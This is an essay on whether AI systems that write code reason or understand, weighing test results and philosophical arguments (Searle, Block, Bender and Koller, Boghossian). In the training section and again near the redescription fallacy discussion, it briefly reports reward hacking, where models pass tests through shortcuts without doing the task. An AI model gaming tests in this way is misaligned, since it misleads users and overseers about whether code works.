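# Do AI systems that write code reason? Statistical convergence, understanding and trust

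## What it means to ask whether a code-writing system reasons

Language models are neural networks that learn to assign probabilities to the next piece of text. After training on enough source code, they can write programs from a description in ordinary English, and within a few years they have gone from finishing single lines to building and repairing whole software projects. People who agree about how well these programs run still disagree about how the models produce them. Some think a model works out what the program has to do, while others think it produces text that is probable given its training code, and that such text often happens to run. The disagreement is partly philosophical, because it depends on what counts as reasoning, and partly practical, because programmers have to decide how far to trust code that no person wrote.

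### How a model writes a program

A language model works on tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a word, part of a word or, in a program, a name, a bracket or an operator. Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Millière and Buckner (2026) write this probability as P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁) in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. Software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text until the program is complete.

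One output drawn in this way is a sample. Because each token is drawn by chance, the same request can produce many different samples. The probability of a whole program is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a program of 20 tokens, each with probability 0.95, has a probability of about 0.36. DeepMind's AlphaCode, an early system for programming contests, drew a large number of samples, filtered them, and reached roughly the level of the median human competitor in simulated contests, according to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025).

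The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers run the network over a huge body of text and code and repeatedly adjust its weights, the numerical strengths of its connections, to raise the probability it gives to the token that came next. The usual penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. It is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but follows instructions badly. To turn it into an assistant, developers then train it on example requests with good answers and on people's rankings of its answers.

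Training for code has a further stage that is important to the dispute. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, developers reward a model for outputs that pass an objective check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this method for mathematics and code. For programs, the check is usually a set of tests. The model writes a program, a computer runs it, and the training procedure makes the kinds of output that passed more probable. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that programming and mathematics suit this method because a computer can easily verify correctness. The reward may be a simple pass or fail, but some methods in the survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) also use test results to locate the fault.

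After such training, "probable" means something closer to "like the code that passed" than to "common in the code that people have published". Code that passes can still be wrong. If the only test expects the output 4 and 7, a program that only prints 4 and 7 will pass it. The problem can get worse when developers replace the tests with a second network that estimates how good a program is. *CodeScaler* (2026), which proposes such a network, reports that earlier attempts often suffered from reward hacking, where a model learns to score well without doing the task.

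The most advanced models also learn to write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before they answer. The trace becomes part of the input for everything the model writes next, so it can serve as scratch paper. Millière and Buckner note that this lets models solve problems with many dependent steps that a single pass through the network cannot solve. Researchers separately study whether the trace is faithful, meaning that it matches the process that actually produced the answer.

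An agent is a language model that acts in a loop. It writes code, runs it, receives the error message as new tokens, and revises. *What role does LLM reasoning play for software tasks?* (February 2025), an article by a Thoughtworks technologist, still treated the inability to look things up mid-reasoning as a puzzle for debugging. Agents now routinely mix reasoning with actions. This makes it less clear who or what is doing the reasoning, because part of the work of finding out what a program does has moved from the network to the computer that runs the code.

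### What a program does

A program is text, and it also has a semantics, which is what it does when it runs. Here is a short program.

```
x = 7
y = 3
x = x - y
y = y + x
print x and y
```

The sign "=" is an instruction to work out the right-hand side and store the result under the name on the left. A program's state is the values of its variables at a given moment, and its execution trace is the sequence of states it passes through.

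| Line just executed | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| x = 7 | 7 | no value yet |
| y = 3 | 7 | 3 |
| x = x - y | 4 | 3 |
| y = y + x | 4 | 7 |

The output is 4 and 7. Computer scientists can make the rules behind such a table completely explicit. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a version called small-step semantics, in which each rule permits one atomic change to a pair consisting of the code still to run and the current state. The third line goes from x = x - y to x = 7 - y, then to x = 7 - 3, then to x = 4, and the stored value of x changes only after that. None of these steps depends on how often anyone has written such a line before.

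Adding one more line before the print, x = y - x, would turn the program into an old trick for swapping the values of two variables without using a third, and it would print 3 and 7. A system that completed this familiar pattern might well answer "3 and 7" for the shorter program too. A system that carried the old value of x into the fourth line would answer "4 and 10". The right answer is less informative than these mistakes, since a system might get it either by tracking the program's state or because its training data included something very similar.

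### The dispute

Someone can doubt that models reason without claiming that they look up stored programs. Millière and Buckner describe a more sophisticated sceptic, who grants that models produce new text but holds that they succeed by interpolation. On this view, a model does well on cases that resemble its training examples and fails on cases that don't, which are called out of distribution. Interpolation suits code because programmers write the same loops and error checks over and over. The sceptic can also point out that pretraining scores the next token and reinforcement learning scores the test result, so a shortcut that reaches the right output scores as well as a derivation of it.

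Researchers can test this view by keeping a program's text the same and changing the rules. If "+" means subtract and "-" means add, the program above prints 10 and −7, and a system that follows the rules it is given should work this out with little extra difficulty. Thimmaiah and colleagues tested 11 leading models of the time on altered rules of this sort. Under the ordinary rules, the models predicted final states with up to 90% accuracy. With altered rules and more complicated programs, accuracy fell by as much as 40 to 60 percentage points. Open-source models in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) also did especially poorly when they had to override the familiar meanings of symbols. These results support the sceptic, but people also make mistakes with reversed signs, and we don't conclude from those mistakes that people can't do arithmetic.

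The opposing side agrees that every output is drawn from a probability distribution, but this doesn't explain why a given token was probable. "4" might get a high probability because it tends to follow similar text, or because the network has in effect computed 7 − 3 and kept the result. The output looks the same in both cases. Millière and Buckner call it the "redescription fallacy" to infer that models only predict tokens, and therefore can't reason, because developers pretrain them to predict tokens. This inference mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does, and it ignores all the training after pretraining.

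There is also a positive argument, based on how many cases a model would have to predict. If the two starting numbers can be any whole numbers below 1,000, the five-line program has a million versions. A network that had learned to track variables would predict the output of every version, whereas memory of particular cases would cover only a few, so training to predict well should favour tracking. This seems a good argument that a model could learn to follow what programs do, but a weaker one that any model has, because a collection of partial rules might do nearly as well on the code that people write.

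The two sides disagree about what sort of computation sets the token probabilities, and about what happens when a program looks unlike anything in the training data, though they can agree on every detail of how tokens are then drawn. Whether a system reasons may also depend on the task. The Thoughtworks article suggested that completing a line or writing a new function needs no step-by-step reasoning, while debugging does, because each step depends on the result of the last. Models have changed a great deal since then, but the suggestion still seems sensible, and general arguments about whether AI reasons about code tend to overlook it.

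### Three things called convergence

"Statistical convergence" is a common shorthand for the sceptical view that a code-writing system arrives at an output because learned patterns make it probable, or because many samples settle on it, and not by following the reasons for it. The phrase is loose, since "convergence" already has at least three other uses in this area, none of which is a claim about reasoning.

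Training converges when further adjustments to the weights no longer reduce the penalty much. This can happen whether the network has learned to track variables or a set of shortcuts instead.

Samples converge when many draws from one model give the same answer. If 90 samples out of 100 are "4 and 7", the model's probability is concentrated on that answer. It could just as well be concentrated on "3 and 7" if the trick for exchanging variables were common enough in the training data. Developers use agreement among samples to choose answers, but how closely agreement tracks correctness has to be tested by experiment.

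Convergence can also mean that separately trained networks come to organise information in similar ways, so that two programs that one network represents similarly are also represented similarly in another. This might happen because both networks have picked up the real structure of programs, or because both learned from much the same code.

Any of these facts can be true without the others. A model whose training has fully converged may still give varying answers to the same hard question, and two models with similar internals may make the same mistake.

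### Four questions, and how tests bear on them

We can ask whether a code-writing system reasons, whether it understands, whether it can explain what it did, and whether it is reliable. In a good human programmer the answers tend to go together, which is probably why people treat these as one question when they talk about machines.

An interpreter, the software that executes code, will get 4 and 7 from the example every time, yet hardly anyone would credit it with understanding. A student who works through the lines in order and slips on the subtraction has reasoned but got the wrong answer. Someone who understands the program can usually go beyond running through the lines and see that the final value of y equals the starting value of x, whatever the two numbers are, because the third line subtracts y and the fourth adds it back. This reasoning is explanatory because its steps both support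 the answer and show why it is right. A system might also print a flawless line-by-line account that had nothing to do with how it reached its answer.

Reliability depends on what the user wants from the code. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* stresses that code can work as intended and still be insecure. It cites evaluations of more than a hundred models in which about 45% of the generated programs contained known security weaknesses.

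Philosophers disagree about how much reasoning requires, and some of their definitions would exclude language models almost from the start. None of the four questions is about consciousness. Millière and Buckner discuss that separately and report an emerging consensus that current language models are unlikely to be conscious. Someone who accepts this can still take either side on whether the models reason.

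Interpreting test results requires a distinction that the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in 1965 between competence, a system's underlying ability, and performance, how it does on a particular occasion. A model may pass a test without having the ability being tested, because the questions or close relatives of them were in its training data. It may also fail at something within its ability, as a person who knows how to multiply can fail to multiply two six-digit numbers without paper. For Millière and Buckner, performance is therefore only defeasible evidence of competence, meaning that further evidence can overturn it. But a defender can use the distinction to dismiss every failure as a performance error, and a sceptic can use it to dismiss every success as familiarity with the questions. A claim about competence is therefore worth little unless the person making it can say roughly which results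 would count against it.

Any account of whether code-writing systems reason has to explain how much they can do as of December 2026. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, meaning the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on software tasks, against about five for its predecessor, released two and a half months earlier. Estimates at this length are rough, and the range for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities that matter for AI research and development were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Results on everyday research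 work are more uneven. OpenAI estimated that in October its coding agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The estimated success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users.

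## Arguments that program-writing machines understand nothing, and the replies

Good performance doesn't settle the matter for everyone, because some of the best-known arguments against machine understanding are meant to hold even if the machine performs perfectly. Two philosophers made such arguments around 1980, with conversation in mind. Their arguments apply only partly to code, and a later argument about language models changes considerably when the text is a program.

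### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, John Searle (1980) responded to researchers who held that a suitably programmed computer literally understands. His example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. If a man in a story storms out of a restaurant because his hamburger arrived burned, such a program can answer that he didn't eat it, even though the story doesn't state this.

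Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a story in Chinese and some questions about it. He knows no Chinese and can identify the characters only by their shapes, but he has rules in English for matching characters with other characters. By following the rules, he gives answers that nobody outside can distinguish from a native speaker's, but he has no idea what the story is about.

1. In the room, Searle does everything that a computer does when it runs the program.
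2. He doesn't understand Chinese.
3. So running the program isn't enough for understanding Chinese, in him or in a computer.

Searle argues that programs work on symbols by their shape alone and so have "only a syntax but no semantics", and that any meaning is in the minds of the people who write the program and read its output. He accepts that a machine could think, since he regards brains as machines, and he allows that a different chemistry might also produce thought. But he denies that anything could think solely because it runs the right program.

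This argument applies to language models as well as to the explicit rules Schank's team wrote, since a patient man could also do the multiplication and addition that a language model does. Searle considered a similar case, a program that copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. He imagined water pipes in place of the neurons, with the man opening and shutting the valves. He thought neither the man nor the pipes would understand anything.

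The best-known answer is the systems reply, which Searle heard at Berkeley. On this view, the man doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system of man, rules and scratch paper does. Searle responds by imagining that the man memorises the rules and does all the work in his head. The whole system is then inside the man, Searle argues, and the man still doesn't understand Chinese.

This response assumes that if a person doesn't understand something, nothing that goes on inside the person can understand it either, which isn't obvious. Searle considers the idea that the man now contains two subsystems, and replies that the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another, but his opponents dispute this. He also objects that a stomach processes information at some level of description, so his opponents' view would imply that stomachs understand. A defender of that view can say that answering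 any question about any story takes a very particular sort of processing, which stomachs don't do.

The example also relies heavily on our intuitions. For a network with 100 billion weights, producing one token takes roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions. A man who did one per second would need more than 6,000 years to produce a single token. This doesn't show that the system would understand, but our sense that it obviously wouldn't comes from picturing a man with a rulebook, which greatly understates the amount of computation involved.

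Another answer, the robot reply, bears more directly on coding agents. It proposes connecting the computer to a camera and limbs, so that its symbols have causal links to objects in the world. Searle answers that the camera only sends more characters into the room, and the man has no idea where they come from. By the same reasoning, an agent that runs its code and reads the error messages only receives more symbols it doesn't understand. Searle adds that anyone who makes the robot reply concedes his main point, that manipulating symbols isn't enough for understanding. That seems fair against the researchers he was addressing. But someone who thinks a coding agent understands its programs partly because it can run them has no reason to deny that point.

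For a programmer, the argument's more important limit is that it has no bearing on whether the code works. Searle grants that the answers are perfect. His conclusion would be the same whether a model tracked the values of variables or completed a familiar pattern, so no experiment on a model could count for or against it.

### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block reached a narrower conclusion by describing a machine that just looks up its replies. Only finitely many conversations are short enough to type in an hour. Block imagines that programmers list every one in which one party's replies are all sensible, and record the list on tape. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a recorded conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the person replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on.

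The machine would respond sensibly to anything anyone typed, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers thought of every clever remark it makes. So the capacity to respond sensibly isn't enough for intelligence, and how a system produces its responses also matters. Block compares the machine to a man named Jones, who seems brilliant when he plays two chess grandmasters at once but is only copying each one's moves against the other.

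The obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation uses 100 of them. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence. This is a good reply, but it means that the machine isn't a hypothesis about any real system. Tables for programs grow in much the same way. The table for a program that takes four whole numbers below 1,000 would already need a trillion rows. Millière and Buckner point out that language models can memorise only a limited amount and demonstrably produce text that isn't in their training data.

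Block also mentions a more realistic design, which combines a small store of conversations with a bag of tricks. He takes the tricks from a program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist in about 200 lines of code. The program looked for key words and might answer a remark about "my father" with "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. A sceptic could see a code-writing model as a much larger version of this design, with millions of remembered fragments and many partial rules for adapting them.

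That may turn out to be right, but Block's argument doesn't establish it. He says that a machine with general principles of learning and problem-solving would have an intelligence of its own, even though people built it. He also thinks it would be chauvinist to call Martians unintelligent merely because they process information differently from us. Unlike Searle, who thinks it makes no difference which program a computer runs, Block thinks almost everything depends on the program. But he admits that he can't say what the required "richness" of processing consists of, so his argument gives us a reason to look inside a model but little help in judging what we find.

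### Learning meaning from form

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) direct their argument at language models in particular. By "form" they mean anything observable in language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, roughly what a speaker wants to get across by using e. To understand is to recover i from e. Intents concern things outside language, such as coconuts, windows, bank accounts and file systems.

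1. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language.
2. A language model learns from form alone.
3. Form alone doesn't contain enough information to recover the relation.
4. So a language model can't learn meaning, however much text it has.

One argument uses a story about two English speakers on separate islands who message each other through an undersea cable. An octopus that knows no English but is very good at statistics taps the cable. After long practice, it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. It copes with small talk and even gets away with "Cool idea, great job!" when the other person describes a coconut catapult. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has no useful reply because it has never connected the word "stick" with any object.

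Unlike Searle, Bender and Koller predict that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, so evidence can count against them. When they put the bear question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Models have since improved greatly, and Millière and Buckner report that they reliably pass short, controlled Turing tests, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging text. These results seem to undermine the prediction. Bender and Koller could reply that they exempt systems whose later training contains more than form, and that today's assistants learn from people's judgements of their answers as well as from text. But then their argument would no longer apply to the systems that people actually use.

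In 2021, Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues gave this view its famous image in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They described a language model as stringing together bits of language according to how those bits have combined before, without reference to what they mean. Millière and Buckner note that the core concern was about meaning, although people often take "parrot" to imply word-for-word repetition, so showing that models write programs nobody has written before is not enough to answer it.

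The parrot and the octopus both seem to understand because readers interpret their messages generously. Someone who receives a vague but fluent message assumes that the sender meant something and fills in a meaning. This plausibly explains why chatbots seem to understand small talk, but it works much less well for code. A computer can't fill in a sensible meaning for a line that uses a variable with no value, so the program stops. Readers' generosity therefore can't explain why a model's programs run, though it may well explain why users believe the programs do what they wanted.

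### When the text is a program

For the programming language Java, Bender and Koller leave intents aside and take the meaning of a program to be a function from its inputs to its outputs. They imagine training a model on all the well-formed Java on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, with no compiler and no examples of inputs and outputs, and then asking it to execute a program. They agree that this test is ridiculous and say that this is the point, since nothing in such training would show the model what programs do.

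Colleagues pointed out to Bender and Koller that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which are short checks that a piece of code returns the right output for a given input. Bender and Koller accept that a system could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developer equipped it to recognise and interpret them. They call the result partial grounding, meaning a partial connection to something beyond the text.

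This concession seems larger than they make it sound. Suppose someone turns the five-line program from the previous section into a function called f, which takes the two starting numbers and returns the final values of x and y. Suppose also that the training text contains this line:

```
assert f(7, 3) == (4, 7)
```

The word "assert" makes a program stop unless the condition after it is true. When a model has read a function's definition and reached the double equals sign in an assertion about its output, it gets a lower training penalty if it gives a high probability to the correct output. Across many functions and inputs, working out what the function returns is a very good way to lower the penalty, and nobody has to tell the model that the line is a test. Tutorials that show a program's output below its code give similar evidence. Reinforcement learning on test results then adds feedback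 from running the model's own programs.

Current code-writing models have therefore had the kind of evidence that Bender and Koller's imaginary model lacked, though how well they have used it is a separate question. Bender and Koller say that a system that has learned the semantics of a programming language knows how to execute code in it. By that standard, the models that Thimmaiah and colleagues tested succeeded in part, since they did well under the ordinary rules and much worse under altered ones.

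Code is an easy case because the designers of a programming language fix what every construct does, and anyone can check by running it. But they don't fix what a program is for. Suppose a shop owner asks for a script that removes duplicate customers from a list, and a model writes one that deletes any row whose name and postcode have already appeared. Running the script shows which rows it deletes, but not whether two entries for Maria Silva at one postcode are a single customer or a mother and daughter. That depends on the people the rows stand for and on what the owner wants the list for. Bender and Koller leave intents out of their account of Java because programming languages are designed to be unambiguous. This is reasonable for an operator like "==" but much less so for a column called "customer".

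One might even doubt that the word "customer" refers to anything when a model writes it. Some philosophers reply with Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam's theory that a word refers to a thing through a chain of earlier uses that leads back to it. On this theory, people can refer to things they know little about. Millière and Buckner describe several attempts to extend the theory to language models, which learn their words from people who already use them to refer. The main difficulty is that Kripke required each speaker to intend to use a name as earlier speakers did, and it isn't clear that a model can intend anything. Some defenders answer that a model's design can substitute for this intention, because it makes the model continue existing patterns of use.

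New names are harder to explain because they have no earlier use from which to inherit a reference, and a model that writes code coins them constantly. Programming languages remove part of the difficulty. If a model names a variable "retry_count", the rules of the language tie the name to a stored value whatever anyone intends. Whether that value really counts retries depends on the rest of the program and on what it is connected to. Even a model whose word "customer" refers perfectly well might still delete the daughter's record. Reference gives a system something to be right or wrong about, but it doesn't ensure that the system is right, which is what the shop owner needs.

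### Meaning as role, and competence without comprehension

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) question whether meaning requires a link to something outside language. They draw on conceptual role semantics, which holds that a concept's meaning is its role in a network of inferences. "Justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful, though neither refers to a clear object in the world. Text is full of evidence about how people reason with such concepts. If a concept's meaning is its role, and models can learn that role from text, then they can learn meaning from text.

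Millière and Buckner list several problems with the theory that a symbol's meaning comes from its role in a network of symbols. If meaning depends on the whole network, a change anywhere could change every meaning in it. It is also hard to explain how roles among symbols determine the conditions under which a sentence is true. Block, who developed a version of the theory in the 1980s, required the roles to connect sensory inputs with behaviour, and language models have neither in any straightforward sense.

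All three problems are milder for code. The definition of a programming language fixes what "while" does, so its meaning doesn't change when someone's other beliefs change. The same rules determine what a program will output, and therefore whether a statement about its output is true. An agent also has inputs and outputs of a sort, because it runs programs and reads the results. The remaining worry, which experiments can settle but philosophy can't, is that a model has picked up correlations that match the role of "=" in familiar programs but fail elsewhere, as they would in a system that answered "3 and 7" for anything resembling the variable swap.

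The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the phrase "competence without comprehension" for skill that doesn't require understanding. Termites build elaborate mounds although no termite has a plan of one, and a calculator does arithmetic without knowing what a number is. He thought that nature and engineering both produce skill first, and that comprehension develops gradually from many simpler skills.

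Sceptics can borrow Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension" to say that models write good code and comprehend none of it, but this leaves out his view that comprehension comes in degrees. On his account, a system would already have a good part of comprehension if it could write a function, predict what it will return, find the fault when it fails, and change it after the shop owner explains about the mother and daughter. Someone who thinks a further ingredient is missing needs to argue for it. Searle also accepts that understanding comes in degrees, and says he understands English better than French and French better than German, but he insists that a programmed computer has zero understanding.

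The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes "performance without competence" in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). Her example is a student who has memorised a textbook solution but can't solve a slightly different version of the problem. The phrase sounds like Dennett's, but he accepts that the skill is real and asks how it relates to understanding. Mitchell asks whether the skill is there at all, which matters more to someone about to run the code.

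### The argument from ordinary attribution

Programmers often say that a model found the bug or thought the list was already sorted, as they would of a colleague. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), treat such talk as evidence. As Millière and Buckner present the argument, our everyday practice of recognising acts such as answering a question is reliable, and it leads us to say, consistently and literally, that language models answer questions. This gives us a strong initial reason to believe that they do. Answering only makes sense as an act if the one answering has beliefs and intentions, so the same reason supports attributing those to the models as well.

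Searle answered this long before. We also say that a thermostat perceives changes in temperature, and he thinks such remarks prove nothing, because we naturally extend our own purposes to our tools. He agrees that we would find it irresistible to credit a robot with a mind if it behaved just like a person and we knew nothing more about it. But he thinks we would stop doing so once we learned that a formal program explained all its behaviour.

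That last step relies on Searle's view of programs, but other cases challenge the argument without relying on that view. Mitchell retells the story of Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s who convinced many scientists that he could do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner or when the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans had been reading unconscious signals in people's faces. Mitchell also mentions an AI system that answered questions about diagrams in scientific papers but turned out not to need the diagrams, because the wording of the questions revealed the answers.

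In each of these cases, and in that of Jones the chess player, someone discovered a particular fact about how the performance was produced. Nobody refuted Hans by pointing out that horses are made of muscle and bone, and it seems no better a refutation to say that a model is only doing statistics. Finding that the model answers "3 and 7" for every program that looks like a swap would be much more damaging. So Cappelen and Dever seem right that ordinary attribution is a reasonable starting point. It is weaker for language models than for people, though, because models learn from human writing and might pick up the signs we rely on without having what those signs usually indicate.

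Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, sensibly argues that using human terms for a system does harm when they imply abilities it lacks, and that avoiding them does harm when this implies it lacks abilities it has. Only people and animals once lifted objects, but nobody now minds saying that a forklift lifts a crate. Bender and Koller are stricter. They think that "understand" is a gross overclaim if it means human understanding, and that anyone who uses it as a technical term should define it.

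### What the redescription fallacy refutes

Everyday scepticism often rests on a simpler argument than any of these, the redescription fallacy, which infers a limit on what models can do from how developers train them. Natural selection favours animals that leave more descendants, but bats do more than leave descendants. They also locate moths by echo, an ability that evolved because it helped their ancestors survive and breed. Similarly, a network might learn to compute 7 − 3 because doing so improves its predictions of the next token.

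Identifying the fallacy refutes that argument but not the more careful ones. None of Searle's premises is about training. Block's argument concerns how a system produces its responses, whatever objective it was trained on. Bender and Koller do argue from training, but their point is that no learner can recover a relation that has left no trace in its data. They may be wrong about code, but they don't commit this fallacy. Millière and Buckner themselves accept that facts about an untrained model can settle some questions. For example, mathematicians can prove that networks of a given design can't solve certain problems without changes to the design or to how people run them.

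The fallacy also gives us no reason to think that a particular model does reason. Some researchers describe abilities that "emerge" from next-token prediction although nobody trained for them. Millière and Buckner observe that such abilities can often be traced to the training data, and that it is not very surprising for a model trained on thousands of chess games to produce plausible moves. The same explanation could apply when a model writes a sorting routine, since programmers have published so many of them.

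Inferring understanding from a training objective is also a mistake. Developers now reward models for programs that pass tests, but models could earn that reward through shortcuts, without learning what the programs do.

### The dispute in 2026

Opinions still differ widely. Voices of VR's *Socratic Dialogue on the Future of AI XR* quotes a 2025 book by Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who call "AI" a marketing term for technologies whose sellers profit when people think they are similar to humans. In Mindscape's *Chandra Sripada on How LLMs and Humans Are Cognitive Cousins* (2026), the philosopher Chandra Sripada draws on methods cognitive scientists use to study people and argues that language models think more like humans than we suppose.

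Masley and Mitchell disagree less than their reputations as believer and sceptic suggest. Masley holds that thinking and understanding mostly don't depend on consciousness, and that current models seem to have what real thinking and understanding require. But Masley doesn't claim that models have minds like ours or are conscious. Mitchell says that these systems learn and reason very differently from people, which still allows that they reason. She also doubts that real understanding is a single thing, and recalls a philosopher who distinguished 25 types. She suggests that models may understand along one dimension but not another, since they can write a coherent short story and then fail in odd ways when asked questions about it.

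For code, the most important disagreement between Masley and Mitchell is about unfamiliar problems. Masley thinks the choice of words matters because people who deny that AI can think go on to predict that it will never extend a line of reasoning to a case it hasn't seen. Mitchell is unsure what would count as a new case for a model trained on nearly everything people have written about mathematics or code, and says she doesn't know how to talk about whether such a model transfers what it has learned.

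## What would count as reasoning about a program, or understanding one

Block left open what sort of processing intelligence requires, and philosophers who study inference have tried to be more exact. Some of their accounts are so strict that perhaps only people meet them, while others include birds. A system that correctly predicts "4 and 7" for the five-line program could satisfy some of these accounts but not others. Accounts of understanding have different requirements, mainly the ability to explain a program and to cope when somebody changes it.

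### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Paul Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, gives the example of waking up and remembering that it rained last night. You know that if it rained, the streets are wet, so you conclude that the streets are wet and choose your shoes accordingly. This takes hardly any effort, but Boghossian regards it as something you do, not just something that happens to you. His Taking Condition is that a person who infers must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of this.

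The condition separates inference from association. Boghossian describes a depressed man who thinks about the world's suffering whenever he notices that he is having fun. The gloomy thought depends on the content of the cheerful one, but he hasn't inferred it, and it would be odd to accuse him of bad logic.

Suppose a system has worked through the program to the point where x = 4 and y = 3. To meet the Taking Condition, it would have to regard those values and the line y = y + x as a reason to conclude that y becomes 7, and draw that conclusion for that reason. A system that produced "7" because 7 tends to follow similar text would fail. An interpreter would also fail, because it calculates 7 from 4 and 3 without regarding anything as a reason.

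In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (2018), Boghossian explicitly excludes machines from his account of inference because we don't hold them responsible for their reasoning. At best, we hold their designers, builders or users responsible. This exclusion follows from his choice of subject. He says he is interested in inference as epistemology needs it, where a person bases one belief on another and we can praise or blame them for reasoning well or badly. He allows that a looser notion may well fit what we call inference in animals and machines. So his paper doesn't show that language models can't reason in any sense that matters to a programmer.

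The best-known objection to the Taking Condition is a regress that Lewis Carroll described in 1895. Suppose that taking the premises to support the conclusion means having a further belief, "if x is 4 and y is 3, then y + x is 7". Getting from the premises and this belief to the conclusion seems to require another inference. That inference would require another such belief, and so on, so nobody would ever conclude that y + x is 7.

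Boghossian once thought this problem couldn't be solved but now thinks he can answer it. He argues that we don't need an inference to arrive at the taking, because in basic cases we just have a vivid impression that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Nor do we need one to act on it. A tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to her left, and a forehand if it comes to her right, doesn't make an inference each time a ball arrives. The example is persuasive, but it relies on the idea that a general state can govern particular steps without further reasoning. If it can, it is less clear why that state has to be a taking and not simply a rule that the system follows. Wright (2012), in a comment on Boghossian's original paper, agreed that as long as the Taking Condition stands, the regress remains even if we treat the process as unconscious, and concluded that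 we should drop the condition.

Critics also complain that the condition over-intellectualises ordinary thought. Declan Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the condition can't plausibly explain all the knowledge we normally think we gain by inference. Boghossian replies that taking can be tacit. People first learn to operate a phone by following explicit rules, and later do it while thinking about something else. The rules still guide them, and they try to recall the rules if the phone doesn't respond. He thinks a willingness to put "so" before a conclusion shows the same kind of tacit guidance. This may be good evidence of such guidance in people, but it is poor evidence in language models, which have learned from human writing where "so" usually goes.

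### Rules built into the system

Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions* (2018), set aside questions of justification and ask what distinguishes inference from association as a psychological process. Their main test is what it takes to change each one. If you learned that bananas are really red and that you had been fooled by an elaborate prank, you would stop inferring that something is yellow because it's a banana. Breaking an association takes repeated experience of each thing without the other, and good reasons don't do it.

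They also cite an experiment on unconscious inference. People saw a statement of the form "if p, then q" for 2.5 seconds, followed by p for only 50 milliseconds, with patterns before and after it to keep it out of awareness. This made q easier to process. When the experimenters flashed q instead, p did not become easier to process. A simple association from seeing p and q together should have worked in both directions, so the participants seem to have drawn the valid inference without knowing that they had seen the second premise.

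Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum call the basic process a bare inferential transition. A move from one internal state to another counts as one if it meets these conditions:

1. Both states have a structure like that of a sentence, with parts that combine in definite ways.
2. The system has a built-in rule of the form "if a state like this, then a state like that", and the two states fit the rule because of how their parts are arranged.
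3. No intervening factor is responsible for the move.

A rule that leads from one sort of state to another is built in if, other things being equal, the system always produces the second when it has the first. The system doesn't need to represent the rule or believe it, so Carroll's regress never starts. The definition also doesn't depend on where the rule came from, so it seems to allow for rules that a network acquires in training.

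To pass with the five-line program, a system would need internal states with separate parts for names and values, and a rule for replacing any name with its stored value, which would take it from x − y to 7 − 3. The subtraction is harder to classify, because the rules have to be logical ones that ignore subject matter, and it is a fact about numbers that 7 − 3 is 4. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum count a similar step, from "apples are red" to "apples are coloured", as inference only if the thinker also represents the fact that red things are coloured and applies a general rule to it. By analogy, the system would have to represent the fact that 7 − 3 is 4 and combine it with what it knows about the program, rather than rely on "4" often following "7 − 3".

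A system can have a built-in rule and still break it most of the time because of performance errors. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum limit such errors to interference from another system and lower-level faults such as brain damage, so not every wrong answer can be excused this way. Someone defending a model that answered "3 and 7" would need to find both the rule for tracking values and whatever had interrupted it. Millière and Buckner describe roughly this kind of evidence for syllogisms. Language models can form a circuit that handles them on any subject, but knowledge stored elsewhere in the model can override it when a valid conclusion conflicts with that knowledge.

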